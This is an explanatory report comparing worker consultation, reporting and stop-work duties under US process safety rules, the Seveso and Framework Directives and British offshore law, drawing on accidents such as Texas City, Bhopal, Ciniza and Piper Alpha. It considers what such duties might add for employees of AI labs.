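# Worker participation duties in process safety and aviation safety rules, and their use for AI labs

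## What worker participation duties are and where they came from

Worker participation duties legally require a company to involve its staff in managing major hazards. Chemical plants must consult workers on hazard analyses and emergency plans, and airlines must run confidential reporting systems. The question is what similar duties would add to the channels for reporting safety concerns that laws and company policies already give employees of AI labs in December 2026. An AI lab is a company that trains large AI models and releases them to the public or to other businesses. Its staff train the models and test them before release, so they may see a dangerous capability or a skipped test before anyone outside the company can.

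### Process safety and safety management systems

Process safety is the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases from industrial processes. Personal safety concerns slips, falls, vehicle accidents and other mishaps that mostly hurt one worker at a time. A company's personal safety can improve while its process safety gets worse. The best-known example is BP's refinery at Texas City, where an explosion on 23 March 2005 killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP then set up an outside panel under James A. Baker, a former US Secretary of State. The panel (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007) found that BP had worked hard on personal safety, with real success, but had mistaken its falling injury rates for evidence that process safety was also in order. Bowman (2007), a panel member, told a congressional committee in *Written Statement of Retired Admiral Frank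 L. "Skip" Bowman* that these figures had created "a false sense of confidence".

Ordinary injuries are common enough that injury rates show whether a company is preventing them. Explosions are rare, and a refinery can run for years without one while its defences deteriorate. At BP's five US refineries, the panel found that the company did not reliably meet its own standards on equipment inspections, critical alarms and near-miss investigations. Such lapses don't affect the injury rate until there is an accident. The people who see the early signs, such as a valve that sticks or an alarm that everyone has learned to ignore, are mostly operators and mechanics, but they may not report them. At three of the five refineries, including Texas City, the panel found that BP had not established a trusting and open environment between management and workforce.

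A safety management system is an organisation's documented arrangements for finding hazards, controlling risks, checking that the controls work and correcting them. In process safety, organisations find hazards largely through process hazard analysis, a structured team study of what could go wrong in a process, what the consequences would be and what safeguards exist. The *Convention (No.174) concerning the Prevention of Major Industrial Accidents* (1993), a treaty of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, sets out what an employer's documented system must cover. The list includes hazard analysis, technical measures such as design, maintenance and inspection, organisational measures such as training and staffing levels, emergency plans, and consultation with workers. The employer must also discuss the lessons of accidents and near misses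 with workers.

### The accidents behind the rules

Aviation's reporting system goes back to 1 December 1974, when TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop in Virginia on its approach to Dulles Airport, killing everyone aboard. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet too early. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. The Flight Safety Foundation recounts that the United crew reported the close call to their company, which led to a cautionary notice. The notice went to United's own pilots. According to the NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), no system existed for passing such a warning to pilots at other airlines.

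The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air crashes, recommended a national reporting system. According to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997), the Federal Aviation Administration, the aviation regulator, started one in April 1975. The regulator then asked the space agency NASA, which had no part in enforcement, to design and run a permanent system, which opened on 15 April 1976.

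On 10 July 1976 an accident at the ICMESA chemical works in northern Italy contaminated the area around the town of Seveso with dioxin, a highly toxic by-product. Animals died and people fell ill over the following days, and the authorities evacuated the area late and only in part. *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries*, a standard reference work, reports no immediate deaths directly attributable to the dioxin, but says the accident in some ways affected continental European opinion more than Flixborough, the British chemical plant disaster of 1974. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Directive on the Major Accident Hazards* (1979) cited both accidents, along with others at Beek in 1975 and Manfredonia in 1976. The European Community adopted the law in 1982, and it has been known as the Seveso Directive since. According to the Major Accident Hazards Bureau, the Commission's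 technical unit on the subject, its central requirement is that operators take all necessary measures to prevent accidents and limit their consequences. The current version dates from 2012. Eunews (2026) reported that, on the fiftieth anniversary of the accident, the Commission credited the directive with a significant reduction in major-accident risk. However, the Commission was assessing its own legislation, and its claim was about the directive as a whole, not the consultation of workers.

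The American rule took longer and followed more than one disaster. In December 1984 methyl isocyanate, a toxic gas, escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, put the deaths at more than 2,000 in the preamble to its eventual standard, *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992). *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* gives more than 3,800, and *A comparative assessment of major international disasters* cites estimates of up to 10,000 in the first few days. OSHA investigated every American producer and user of the chemical and concluded that its existing standards dealt with routine exposures and spills but did little to prevent a large release. A leak in West Virginia in August 1985, which injured 135 people, supported that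 conclusion. The agency inspected 40 chemical plants and began drafting a new rule.

The draft was still unfinished on 23 October 1989, when an explosion destroyed two plastics plants at the Phillips 66 complex in Pasadena, Texas. A contractor's crew was clearing a blockage from a pipe below a reactor. The valve that should have isolated the pipe was open because someone had connected its air hoses the wrong way round. More than 85,000 pounds of flammable gas escaped and ignited within two minutes. OSHA's *Implications for Safety and Health in the Petrochemical Industry* (1990), a report to the President, counted 23 dead, all of whom worked at the complex, and more than 130 injured. (The 1992 preamble has 24 dead.) Phillips's own safety staff and outside consultants had identified unsafe conditions in a series of audits, but the company had largely ignored them. No one had carried out a process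 hazard analysis or an equivalent study in the polyethylene plants, according to the 1990 report.

The Department of Labor promised to act quickly, and OSHA published its proposed standard in July 1990. OSHA's summary of the proposal lists twelve subjects, from operating procedures to compliance audits, but not employee participation. Congress added that in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 15 November 1990, which ordered a process safety standard and set fourteen minimum elements for it. The third requires employers to consult employees and their representatives on hazard assessments and accident prevention plans, and to give them access to the records. OSHA (1993) confirmed in a letter to a union official that it had taken the standard's language on consultation from the Act.

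### Five entitlements

The phrase "worker participation" can cover five rights that a rule may give an employee: to be informed, to be consulted, to take part, to report in confidence, and to stop work. They are easy to confuse, partly because a single legal text often contains several. Article 20 of the ILO convention, for example, covers information, consultation and interrupting work, but not confidential reports.

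The example of a pump operator at a refinery can help distinguish them. Suppose the operator notices that a pump's seal, the part that stops liquid escaping along the turning shaft, is leaking again a few weeks after its last repair. Something very similar happened at the Ciniza refinery in New Mexico. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), a federal body that investigates chemical accidents but has no enforcement powers, reviewed the refinery's maintenance records. Its report, *Oil Refinery Fire and Explosion* (2005), lists 23 work orders for seal problems or seizures on two pumps in about a year, including three in the week before an accident on 8 April 2004. Each time, the crew repaired or replaced the seal, but management never investigated why the seals kept failing. On the day of the accident, during another seal repair, the crew opened a pump that they wrongly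 believed they had isolated. Hot flammable liquid burst out and caught fire, injuring six employees.

A right to information lets workers see what the company knows about a hazard. The operator could read the process hazard analysis and find out whether the team that wrote it considered a failing seal. If the team did not, this right does not oblige the company to revise the analysis.

Consultation means that the company seeks and considers workers' views before a decision, but management still makes the decision. When the plant next revises its hazard analysis, the operator, or a representative speaking for the whole unit, can raise the leaks before the text is final. Management may listen and still keep the pump. Management usually also decides when to consult, although the ILO convention limits that control somewhat by having workers discuss with the employer any hazard they think could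 cause a major accident.

Taking part means doing some of the safety work oneself. OSHA's *Worker Participation*, which is recommended practice and not law, suggests that workers help to analyse hazards, inspect the site and investigate near misses. An operator on an investigation team could ask for all the work orders and push the team to find a cause. This comes closest to what Ciniza lacked, where many people knew about the leaks but nobody was responsible for explaining them. But the team can only make recommendations. The operator cannot approve the money for a new pump, and a rule that puts workers on the team does not guarantee a place for the worker who noticed the leak.

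The recipients of a confidential report know who wrote it but keep the name from others, so they can call back to ask which seal it was and on which shift. They cannot do this with an anonymous report. Confidentiality is most useful when the reporter is partly at fault, because an operator who restarted the pump without logging the leak could admit it. If the reports go to a central body, its analysts may also notice that the same seal is failing at other plants. Nobody was in a position to make that kind of connection before TWA 514. However, a confidential report does not get the operator a decision about the pump, and the supervisor may still guess who wrote it if only a few people work on the unit.

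Stop-work authority is a worker's right to halt an operation they believe is dangerous, or to call for a halt. Under the ILO convention, workers may interrupt an activity, within the scope of their job and without suffering any disadvantage for it, when their training and experience give them reasonable justification to believe that a major accident is imminent. This is the only entitlement that lets the operator change what happens to the pump that day. But it is poorly suited to a recurring leak, because a drip that has gone on for a year is hardly an imminent danger. The operator would have had a stronger case for shutting down the pump that one Ciniza work order describes as "spraying from seal". Even then, the stoppage would end once the immediate danger had passed, and the cause of the leaks could remain unknown.

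### How they differ from whistleblowing

Whistleblowing is the disclosure of wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it, inside or outside the organisation, under legal protection against retaliation. Whistleblowing law applies when a person already knows of a problem and has decided to report it, and it mainly forbids the employer to punish that person. According to OSHA, section 11(c) of the US Occupational Safety and Health Act bars retaliation against employees who complain to the agency or raise a safety concern with their employer. The pump operator could therefore write to OSHA about the seals, and the refinery could not lawfully dismiss the operator for it. That protection would not give the operator access to the hazard analysis or put anyone from the unit on an investigation team.

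Participation duties require the employer to act first, by informing and consulting workers before anything has gone wrong or anyone has made an accusation. Even a confidential report need not allege wrongdoing. In 1974, for example, the United crew told their company that they had misunderstood a clearance.

Worker participation overlaps somewhat with whistleblowing. Article 20 of the ILO convention also gives workers the right to notify the authorities of a hazard, which is close to whistleblowing. Each of the five entitlements is also less useful to a worker who expects to be sacked for using it.

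### Two reasons for involving workers

The usual argument for these duties, which OSHA also makes, is that workers often know the most about the hazards of their jobs and that they have the most to lose if a safety programme fails.

Many cases support the claim about knowledge. Stein (2026), writing for the labour safety programme at the University of California, Los Angeles, cites the 2010 disaster at the Tesoro refinery in Anacortes, before which workers had noted 31 near misses and the employer had addressed none of them. Such examples need some caution, because people collect them after accidents and nobody counts the ignored warnings at plants that had no accident. Bhopal is weaker evidence than it may look. A union leader complained in writing to the works manager in August 1984, but the passage quoted in the campaign history *The Crime of Union Carbide* is about air pollution and noise.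 Workers can also be wrong. In the CSB's account of the Ciniza fire, some operators judged whether a valve was open by the angle of a removable wrench, which was on the wrong way that day. One mechanic had seen from the indicator on the valve itself that it was open, but did not tell the others, who acted on the belief that it was closed. This supports getting workers to share what they know, but gives little support for simply deferring to whoever is nearest the equipment.

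Workers' knowledge does not by itself explain why the law should require participation, because a manager could ask operators what they know, or order them to share it, without any such law. The OSHA letter answered a union's complaint that a company had told its senior operators to write out step-by-step procedures and had threatened to discipline those who hesitated. OSHA replied that the participation rule was meant to produce a cooperative environment in which information flows in both directions. At Phillips, management already had warnings from its own safety staff, so more information from workers would have helped only if somebody had been obliged to act on it.

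The argument from danger is that people whose lives are at stake in a decision have some claim to a say in it, even if they know nothing the engineers don't. This is a better basis for a legal duty than workers' knowledge, because it holds even where the employer would rather not consult them. It also covers more people than the law does. The explosion at Phillips killed people who worked at the complex, but the gas at Bhopal reached more than 500,000 workers and residents. By this reasoning, the residents had as good a claim to be consulted as Union Carbide's employees.

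## The duty to consult workers in the US process safety standard

The US process safety standard requires a plant to consult its workers but not its neighbours. OSHA issued the standard, 29 CFR 1910.119, in 1992. It applies to processes that involve a dangerous chemical at or above a set quantity. Rath and Johnson (2024), in *OSHA Released New Guidance on the PSM Standard*, count 137 listed chemicals. The threshold is 250 pounds for methyl isocyanate, the gas that escaped at Bhopal, 1,500 pounds for chlorine, and 10,000 pounds for most flammable gases and liquids, according to *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the Code of Federal Regulations. The standard exempts retail facilities, oil and gas drilling, and remote sites with no permanent staff.

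A plant above the threshold must comply with fourteen sets of requirements, or "elements", such as hazard analysis, operating procedures, training, maintenance and emergency planning. Paragraph (c) covers another of these elements, employee participation, in three sentences.

### The three sentences of paragraph (c)

Employers must first develop "a written plan of action" for employee participation. The standard does not prescribe the plan's contents, so an employer need not set up a committee, hold meetings at fixed intervals or involve a minimum number of workers. In its 1993 letter to a union official, OSHA explained that the plan is meant to make the employer actively consider which method of participation suits the workplace. A non-mandatory appendix to the standard suggests a safety committee of employees and managers for companies that have no safety programme yet. According to *Employee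 Participation* (2004), part of a US Department of Energy handbook for its contractors, recent enforcement actions indicated that OSHA expected employers to consult workers about the plan itself.

Employers must consult workers and their representatives on the "conduct and development" of hazard analyses, which means both while preparing an analysis and while carrying it out. For the other elements, such as maintenance and training, the duty covers only "development". Read literally, this would require consultation only while the employer is drawing up the programme.

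The last sentence gives employees and their representatives access to process hazard analyses and to all other information that the standard requires employers to develop. This covers many documents, including equipment diagrams, operating procedures, inspection records, incident reports and compliance audits. It doesn't cover documents that a company writes for its own purposes. The pump operator from the Ciniza example could read the pump's test records, but would have no right under this paragraph to see the memo in which a manager refused to fund a new one.

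### What "consult" means

The standard does not define "consult". Oregon OSHA's *National Emphasis Program (NEP)* (1993), a directive for the state agency's inspectors that was last revised in 2018, gives a detailed definition. Its appendix contains clarifications from a settlement that federal OSHA reached with three labour organisations in April 1993. The main chemical and oil industry associations also agreed to these clarifications.

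Under this definition, consultation is "a two-way dialogue" in which the employer "elicits, and responds to" workers' concerns and suggestions, so emailing everyone a finished hazard analysis does not count. The employer should let all employees know that their concerns are welcome, and must have a way to reply, orally or in writing. It should also seek out people who can contribute something substantial because of their job, knowledge or position.

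The same duties extend to contractors' employees who do comparable work. This matters because contractors often do dangerous maintenance, as at Phillips in 1989, where a contractor's crew was clearing the blocked pipe. Oregon OSHA also expects employers to ask contract workers who regularly deal with a maintenance or change procedure whether it is effective, which goes somewhat beyond the standard's literal wording on "development".

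This is still an interpretation, not part of the regulation. OSHA's letters carry a notice that they cannot create additional obligations for employers. The agency replaced its main enforcement directive on 26 January 2024. According to the N.C. Department of Labor's *CPL 02-01-065* (2024), the new directive consists of questions and responses. One question Rath and Johnson take from it is whether merely informing employees satisfies the duty to consult. Under the 1993 clarifications it does not, and there is little reason to think OSHA has changed its position. *OSHA Updates Enforcement Document for Process Safety Management Standard* (2024), from AIHA, an association of occupational health specialists, describes the new directive as an outline of existing policies.

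Paragraph (c) does not require workers' agreement, and the employer's duty under the clarifications is to respond. The 2024 directive, as quoted in *OSHA PSM Guidance on Incident Investigation* (Paradies, 2024), explicitly allows an employer to reject its own incident investigation team's recommendations. Washington State's regulators apparently thought "participation" was a weak word. In a draft of their own rule, they replaced it with "collaboration", which lawyers writing in The National Law Review took to imply an equal voice for employees.

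An employer has less freedom to ignore a hazard analysis team. Under the clarifications, it may decline one of the team's recommendations only if it can document, in writing and on adequate evidence, at least one of four things:

- the analysis behind the recommendation contains material factual errors;
- the recommendation is not necessary to protect the health and safety of employees or contractors' employees;
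- another measure would give sufficient protection;
- the recommendation is infeasible.

The employer must also tell the team about the rejection and deal with any further recommendations the team makes. An operator who suggests a second isolation valve during consultation is entitled to a reply, which may be oral and need not contain evidence. If the team adopts the same suggestion, the employer has to accept it or justify refusing it in writing. The weight a worker's suggestion carries therefore depends heavily on who is on the team. The second ground also allows an employer to reject a recommendation that would protect only neighbours, which shows how little the standard does for them.

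### Where else the standard brings workers in

Paragraph (c) is the general rule. Several other paragraphs of the standard give workers a role in particular tasks.

| Paragraph | What the employer must do | When |
|---|---|---|
| (e)(4) | Put at least one employee with experience and knowledge of the specific process on the hazard analysis team | At the first analysis and each update, at least every five years |
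| (e)(5) | Communicate the resulting actions to operating, maintenance and other employees whom they may affect | After the analysis, with no fixed deadline |
| (g)(2) | Consult the employees who operate the process on how often to repeat their training | Training itself at least every three years |
| (l)(3) | Inform and train operators, and the maintenance and contract employees whose tasks a change will affect | Before the changed part of the process starts up |
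| (m)(3) | Put at least one person who knows the process on the incident investigation team, including a contract employee if a contractor's work was involved | Investigation begins within 48 hours of the incident |
| (m)(6) | Review the report with everyone whose job tasks are relevant to the findings | After the report, with no fixed deadline |

Apart from paragraph (c), only the training provision uses the word "consult". The two team provisions let workers take part, and the other three require the employer to inform them, sometimes after it has made the decision.

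The team provisions also leave the choice of members largely to management. The employee on the hazard analysis team need not be an operator, so an engineer who works on the unit seems to qualify. Workers have no right to elect that employee. Oregon OSHA says the employer and employees should "ideally" agree on the most capable people, which implies that they need not. On an investigation team, the person who knows the process need not be an employee unless a contractor's work was involved. The standard's non-mandatory appendix accepts hazard analysis teams as small as two people, although it recommends including someone who knows how people actually perform the work.

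Paragraph (e)(5) requires the employer to tell workers what actions it will take, but not which recommendations it has rejected. The team learns of a rejection, but other workers may have to look for it in the employer's records. The employer must keep the documented resolution of each recommendation for the life of the process and give employees access to it.

### Trade secrets

Chemical companies have commercial reasons to keep recipes and equipment designs private, and a broad right of access could give them an excuse to withhold documents. Paragraph (p) addresses this by treating access to information separately from its disclosure to outsiders.

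The standard gives people who do the safety work broader access to trade secrets than other employees. Employers must give all the information they need, "without regard to possible trade secret status", to those who compile process safety information, help with hazard analyses, write operating procedures, investigate incidents, plan for emergencies or carry out audits. The employer may require them to sign a confidentiality agreement. Other employees and their designated representatives are also entitled to trade secrets in the hazard analysis and the other required documents, but subject to the procedures in OSHA's separate standard on informing workers about hazardous chemicals.

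For instance, if the pump operator joined the hazard analysis team, the company could not withhold the liquid's composition as a trade secret, but it could require the operator to keep it confidential. This arrangement is sensible if the company is honest about what is secret. It also means that a worker may know a lot about a hazard but be unable to discuss the details with people outside the plant.

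According to Oregon OSHA, employers must also make information available in a reasonable manner, which may mean supplying copies or lending documents.

### A worked example: changing a relief valve

A relief valve opens automatically when the pressure in a vessel gets too high, releasing some of the contents so that the vessel doesn't burst. Suppose a mechanic finds during a routine inspection that such a valve no longer meets the applicable engineering code. OSHA's *29 CFR 1910.119, Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals* (1994), the directive that guided federal inspectors until 2024, uses a similar example to show how the standard's elements connect. In that example, changing one valve can affect eleven elements.

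Management first has to decide whether the new valve is a "replacement in kind", meaning it satisfies the old valve's design specification. If it does, the rules on managing change do not apply, and the employer has no special duty to tell anyone. In this example, the manufacturer has stopped making the old valve, and the plant chooses a type outside the old specification.

Before making the change, the plant must follow its written change procedure and consider the technical basis for the new valve, the effect on safety and health, any changes to operating procedures, the time needed and who must authorise the work. The standard does not expressly require the plant to consult anyone about this valve. The plant should have consulted workers earlier, when it developed the change procedure. An operator who notices that the new valve would discharge towards a walkway can still raise it, and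 the employer should have a way of responding. Employees and their representatives are also entitled to review the reasons for choosing that type of valve.

If a contractor installs the valve, the plant must tell the contractor about the job's known fire, explosion and toxic hazards, and the contractor must instruct its own workers. Any welding near the process needs a permit.

The firmest deadline is the restart, by which time the employer must have informed and trained the operators, along with the maintenance and contract workers whose tasks the new valve affects. Because the design of the relief system is part of the required process safety information, the employer must also update its records and carry out a pre-startup safety review, which includes confirming that the operators' training is complete. The employer must make the revised operating procedures readily accessible to the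 people who run and maintain the process.

The employer considers the valve again when it next updates the plant's hazard analysis, which may be almost five years later. It must consult workers for that update, and the team must include an employee who knows the process. If the valve sticks in the meantime and nearly causes a catastrophic release, the employer must begin an investigation within 48 hours and later go through the report with the affected staff.

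The operators will therefore hear about the valve before they have to work with it, but not necessarily before the company has bought it. An employer could ask for their advice while it could still change the order. The spirit of the 1993 clarifications favours this, but the text does not clearly require it for an individual change.

### How inspectors test compliance

Until 2024, federal inspectors checked employee participation using a list in a 1994 OSHA directive, with three questions about documents and three for interviews. They checked whether the company had a written plan and whether it provided for consultation and access. They then asked a representative number of employees whether the company had consulted them on hazard analyses, whether it had consulted them on the other elements, and whether it had told them of their right to see documents and honoured that right. Under the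 directive, inspectors also had to ask about unreasonable delays and whether workers got time during working hours to read the material.

If the answer to any question was "no", OSHA was normally supposed to issue a citation, its formal notice of a violation. Inspectors were not normally supposed to class a violation of the standard as "other-than-serious", because OSHA considered that any breach could lead to death or serious physical harm. Formally, this rule covered failing to consult workers as well as failing to maintain a pressure vessel.

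Stein notes that the Occupational Safety and Health Act has also let employees or their representatives accompany inspectors since 1970. Under the 1994 directive, inspectors asked the employee representative about possible deficiencies during the first walk around the plant, and could consider the representative's views when choosing which process to examine.

A company may be able to satisfy most of this duty by writing a plan, filing it and carrying on as before. The Energy Department's handbook includes a sample programme, which a contractor could presumably copy. Federal OSHA has found that refineries and large chemical plants may have an extensive written programme but not put it into practice sufficiently. Oregon OSHA repeats this finding and directs inspectors to check that the actual programme matches the written one. For employee participation, the main way to check is to interview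 people.

A few interviews would expose the crudest kind of paper compliance, a plan that no worker had heard of. They work less well against a company that consults workers and ignores them. An inspector can see a corroded pipe, but has to judge participation from documents and from what workers are willing to say. The participation checklist had only "Not applicable" under "On-site Conditions". In some complaint cases, OSHA also allowed inspectors without specialist chemical training to assess participation. They could find out whether an operator got an answer, but might struggle to judge whether it made technical sense.

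According to the 1994 directive, OSHA could also carry out only a limited number of comprehensive inspections each year, and each region had to select five candidate sites from its list. Complaints and accidents could lead to other inspections. The 2024 directive dropped the checklist, and Rath and Johnson report that inspectors now rely on OSHA's National Emphasis Program, a scheme of targeted inspections, for this standard. The duty to consult workers remains, but employers and unions no longer have that plain list of the questions an inspector will ask.

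### The Tesoro refinery at Anacortes

On 2 April 2010 a heat exchanger, a vessel in which one fluid heats another, burst during a restart at Tesoro's refinery in Anacortes, Washington. The explosion and fire killed seven workers. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) concluded that hot hydrogen had attacked the steel over the years and weakened it from within. It also found that the exchangers had a history of leaking during restarts and that management had come to accept the leaks as normal.

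The operators knew about the leaks, but nobody standing next to the exchanger could see the damage inside the steel. Finding it would have taken specialised inspection, or an engineer who questioned whether that steel was suitable for the conditions. Better consultation could have brought the leaks into the hazard analysis, but would not by itself have revealed the cracks. It might still have saved lives, because restarting leaky equipment took extra people, and dealing with the leaks could have allowed the plant to keep more of them away from the exchangers.

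The Anacortes refinery was subject to Washington's version of the process safety standard, which required it to consult its workers. This duty did not ensure that the refinery responded to the 31 near misses they had noted. According to Stein, the CSB counted the Anacortes accident among four major accidents to which a lack of employee participation contributed.

One reading of this is that the rules were adequate and the company did not follow them. The standard requires an investigation of any incident that "could reasonably have resulted in a catastrophic release", and a documented response to the findings. If some of the 31 near misses were that serious, the refinery should have investigated them with a team that included someone who knew the process. The other reading is that the rules left too much to management. A company that regards leaks as routine will probably not classify them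 as potential catastrophes, so the investigation duty never applies. Workers would then have only the right to be consulted, and a bare acknowledgement might count as a response.

The second reading is hard to dismiss, because the people who decide whether a leak is serious have often grown used to it.

Stein describes a different failure at the Sierra Chemical Company, another of the four cases, where the CSB found that workers' lack of involvement in developing safety programmes and their poor understanding of safety procedures led to a fatal explosion. Paragraph (c) addresses that problem quite directly, since it requires employers to consult workers while developing their programmes. At Anacortes, workers had already spoken up but lacked a way to make the company act.

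### The unfinished revision

OSHA has been working on a revision of the standard for more than a decade. Rath and Johnson list a request for information in 2013, a review of the effects on small businesses that ended in 2016, and a public meeting in October 2022. In February 2024 the agency was still analysing comments.

In January 2026, OSHA's *Supporting Statement for the Information Collection Requirements* asked to extend approval of the existing standard's paperwork. This is weak evidence about the agency's plans, because OSHA needs that approval while the current rule is in force. On 13 August 2026, the regulation's text in eCFR still had the same three sentences on employee participation that the Energy Department had printed in its handbook in 2004.

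## Consultation under the Seveso Directive and European safety law

The Seveso Directive gives a plant's neighbours a say in planning for accidents, which the US standard does not, but its express duty to consult workers is much narrower than the US one. Article 12 of the current version, the European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), requires operators to consult the people who work on the site when drawing up internal emergency plans. Public authorities write a separate external plan for the surrounding area and must give the public an early opportunity to comment on it. European workers get most of their other consultation rights from general workplace law.

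### Emergency plans and the safety management system

The Seveso Directive sorts sites into two tiers by the quantity of dangerous substances they hold. Only upper-tier sites must have an internal emergency plan. Lower-tier sites cover emergencies in their general accident prevention policy, according to the Joint Research Centre's *Internal Emergency Planning* (2022), a set of criteria that Seveso inspectors developed to share good practice.

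The European Union lists the plan's contents in Annex IV. The plan must identify the people who can start emergency procedures and the person who coordinates the response on site. It must also describe how the plant would control foreseeable events that could lead to a major accident, how it would warn people on site, and what they should do when warned. The operator must test and review the plan at least every three years.

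Workers can contribute a lot to such a plan. They may know that nobody can hear the alarm inside the compressor building, or that the night shift has too few people to fill all the emergency roles. But the plan mostly covers what happens after something goes wrong, so the pump operator from the Ciniza example could use this consultation to ask how the crew would isolate a burning pump, but not why its seals keep failing.

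Article 12 does not define consultation or specify how early it must start. The inspectors' criteria partly fill this gap by calling for "timely consultation" on both the first version and updates, but they are non-binding guidance. Among subcontractors, the duty covers only "long-term relevant subcontracted personnel". A maintenance crew brought in for a two-week shutdown seems to fall outside it, even though its members would need to know where to go in an emergency.

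Annex III deals more directly with prevention. It lists what a site's safety management system must address, including hazard identification, changes to the plant, and the reporting and investigation of near misses. It also lists the involvement of employees and subcontracted personnel who are important for safety, but does not define "involvement". The annex mentions it under "organisation and personnel", next to training, but not in the items on hazard identification, plant changes or near misses. If a company held regular safety meetings and invited suggestions, an inspector would struggle to prove that it had broken this requirement.

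### The Framework Directive

The broader duty comes from *Council Directive 89/391/EEC* (1989), usually known as the Framework Directive. It applies to all public and private sectors, except certain activities of bodies such as the armed forces and the police. It covers all risks at work, and only rules that protect workers better can override it, so a Seveso site must comply with both directives. Each member state writes the requirements into its own law and may add stricter ones.

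Article 11 requires employers to consult workers or their representatives on "all questions relating to safety and health at work". For any measure that may substantially affect safety and health, employers must either let them take part "in a balanced way" or consult them "in advance and in good time". Article 6 also requires employers to consult them on the safety consequences of planning and introducing new technologies.

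This would matter for the relief valve discussed earlier, because the US standard does not clearly require consultation on that change. Under the Framework Directive, the employer must involve workers beforehand if the new valve could substantially affect safety. An operator who saw that the valve would discharge towards a walkway could raise the problem while the company could still choose another design.

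The directive does not define "balanced participation", though it does define "worker", "employer" and "prevention". Article 11 lists the phrase alongside consultation and the right to make proposals, so it presumably means something more than either, such as a joint committee of workers and employers. The directive leaves the details to "national laws and/or practices". It does not give workers a veto, because under Article 9 the employer decides on protective measures, and under Article 5 the employer is responsible for safety regardless of workers' own obligations.

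The directive gives safety representatives rights that make consultation more practical. They may see the employer's risk assessment, its accident records and information from inspection agencies. The employer must give them paid time off and the means to do the job, and may not put them at a disadvantage for doing it.

Workers who consider the employer's measures inadequate may appeal to the national safety authority, and their representatives must be able to submit observations when inspectors visit. The wording does not require them to show that the employer has broken a particular rule. But the directive sets no deadline for an answer and no rules for what the authority must do with an appeal, so the value of the right to appeal depends heavily on national law and the inspectorate.

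The Framework Directive covers offices as well as factories, and therefore AI labs with staff in the European Union. But it protects only the safety and health of workers. This limit matters less at a chemical plant, because an explosion that would harm the neighbours would usually harm the operators first. A dangerous AI model might harm many people without endangering the staff who trained it, and a duty to consult on safety "at work" probably would not extend to the model's release.

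### Belgium's workplace committees

Belgium, for example, connects the two directives through workplace committees for prevention and protection at work, which include workers' representatives. *SEVESO 2023* (2023), a guide by the Belgian trade union ACCG, sets out what these committees should do at Seveso sites.

According to the guide, all Seveso companies in Belgium, both upper- and lower-tier, have an internal emergency plan. The employer should give the committee this plan, the external plan, a list of the chemicals on site with their volumes, and the safety report. In the safety report, an upper-tier operator demonstrates that it has identified its major-accident hazards and taken the necessary measures. Committee members should also know the name of the government inspector responsible for the site, be told about inspection visits and the resulting reports, and take part in emergency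 exercises and debriefings.

A committee with all of this could compare the safety report with what its members see on shift and take any discrepancy to a named inspector. However, the guide is a union's interpretation. The union argues that the committee has authority over Seveso matters because Belgian law already gives it authority over chemical risks. It writes that the committee "should" be involved in drawing up the emergency plan, but "must" be able to consult the plan regularly.

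### British offshore law after Piper Alpha

The strongest European version of these duties applies to oil and gas installations in British waters. It followed the explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea, which killed 167 people in July 1988. Cecil Parkinson, the energy secretary, told Parliament on 12 June 1989 that he had laid new regulations before it (Hansard, *HC Deb 12 June 1989 vol 154 c268W*, 1989).

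*The Offshore Installations (Safety Representatives and Safety Committees) Regulations 1989* entitle the workforce to elect safety representatives. The installation manager divides the workforce into constituencies of three to forty people, and each may elect one representative, by secret ballot if there is more than one candidate. Contractors can vote and stand on the same terms as the operator's employees, since the "workforce" includes everyone working on or from the installation except the manager. Only people who expect to stay 48 hours or less may be left without a constituency.

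Representatives may investigate hazards, accidents and complaints. With written notice, they may inspect any part of the installation that they have not inspected in the previous three months. They may also seek advice from people outside the installation. If two or more representatives believe that an activity creates an imminent risk of serious injury, they take the matter to the manager, who must send a written report to a government inspector. A representative may also write to the inspector directly. These reports inform the regulator of the danger but do not by themselves stop the activity.

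Each installation with a representative must also have a safety committee that meets at least every three months. The manager chairs the committee, all the representatives belong to it, and management may appoint only one other member. The representatives can therefore outnumber management, but the committee can only make recommendations.

In his 1990 report, Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry into Piper Alpha, recommended that regulators, operators and contractors all support workforce involvement in safety. *Play your part!*, a leaflet from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, quotes the recommendation. Britain then required each installation to have a safety case, a documented argument, with evidence, that it is safe enough to operate. The *Amendments to the Offshore Installations Representatives and Safety Committees 1989*, made in 1992, entitled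 representatives to a written summary of the safety case. Representatives may also see the whole document and have copies of any parts they need for their work.

The company must consult representatives while it prepares the safety case, so they can challenge the argument before the regulator receives it. Since 1995 it has also had to consult them in good time on new technology and on any measure that may substantially affect the workforce's safety, much as the Framework Directive requires. In 2005 Britain extended the duty to consult on the safety case to cover its revisions and reviews. HSE's *Duty holder consultation with safety representatives in safety cases* explains that the company must now summarise in the safety case how it consulted them. *Particulars to be included in a safety case*, a schedule to the later regulations, requires this summary to cover any worker involvement in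 preparing the safety case too.

An inspector can check the summary against what representatives remember. The summary does not have to show that their advice changed anything, and companies did not need HSE's approval for the revisions that added it.

The regulations also allow employers to withhold some information from representatives, including anything whose disclosure would cause "substantial injury" to the business for reasons unrelated to health and safety. The right to see the safety case has no such exception. An employer that breaks the regulations commits a criminal offence unless it proves that it exercised due diligence and did not consent to the failure.

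### What inspectors found offshore

In 2010 HSE carried out 41 inspections covering 25 companies to check compliance with these regulations. It found satisfactory compliance on 23 installations and sent formal letters about the other 18, according to SHP's *HSE encouraged by offshore safety-rep findings* (2011). Inspectors gave verbal advice at 16 of the 23, so the other seven apparently needed neither a letter nor advice.

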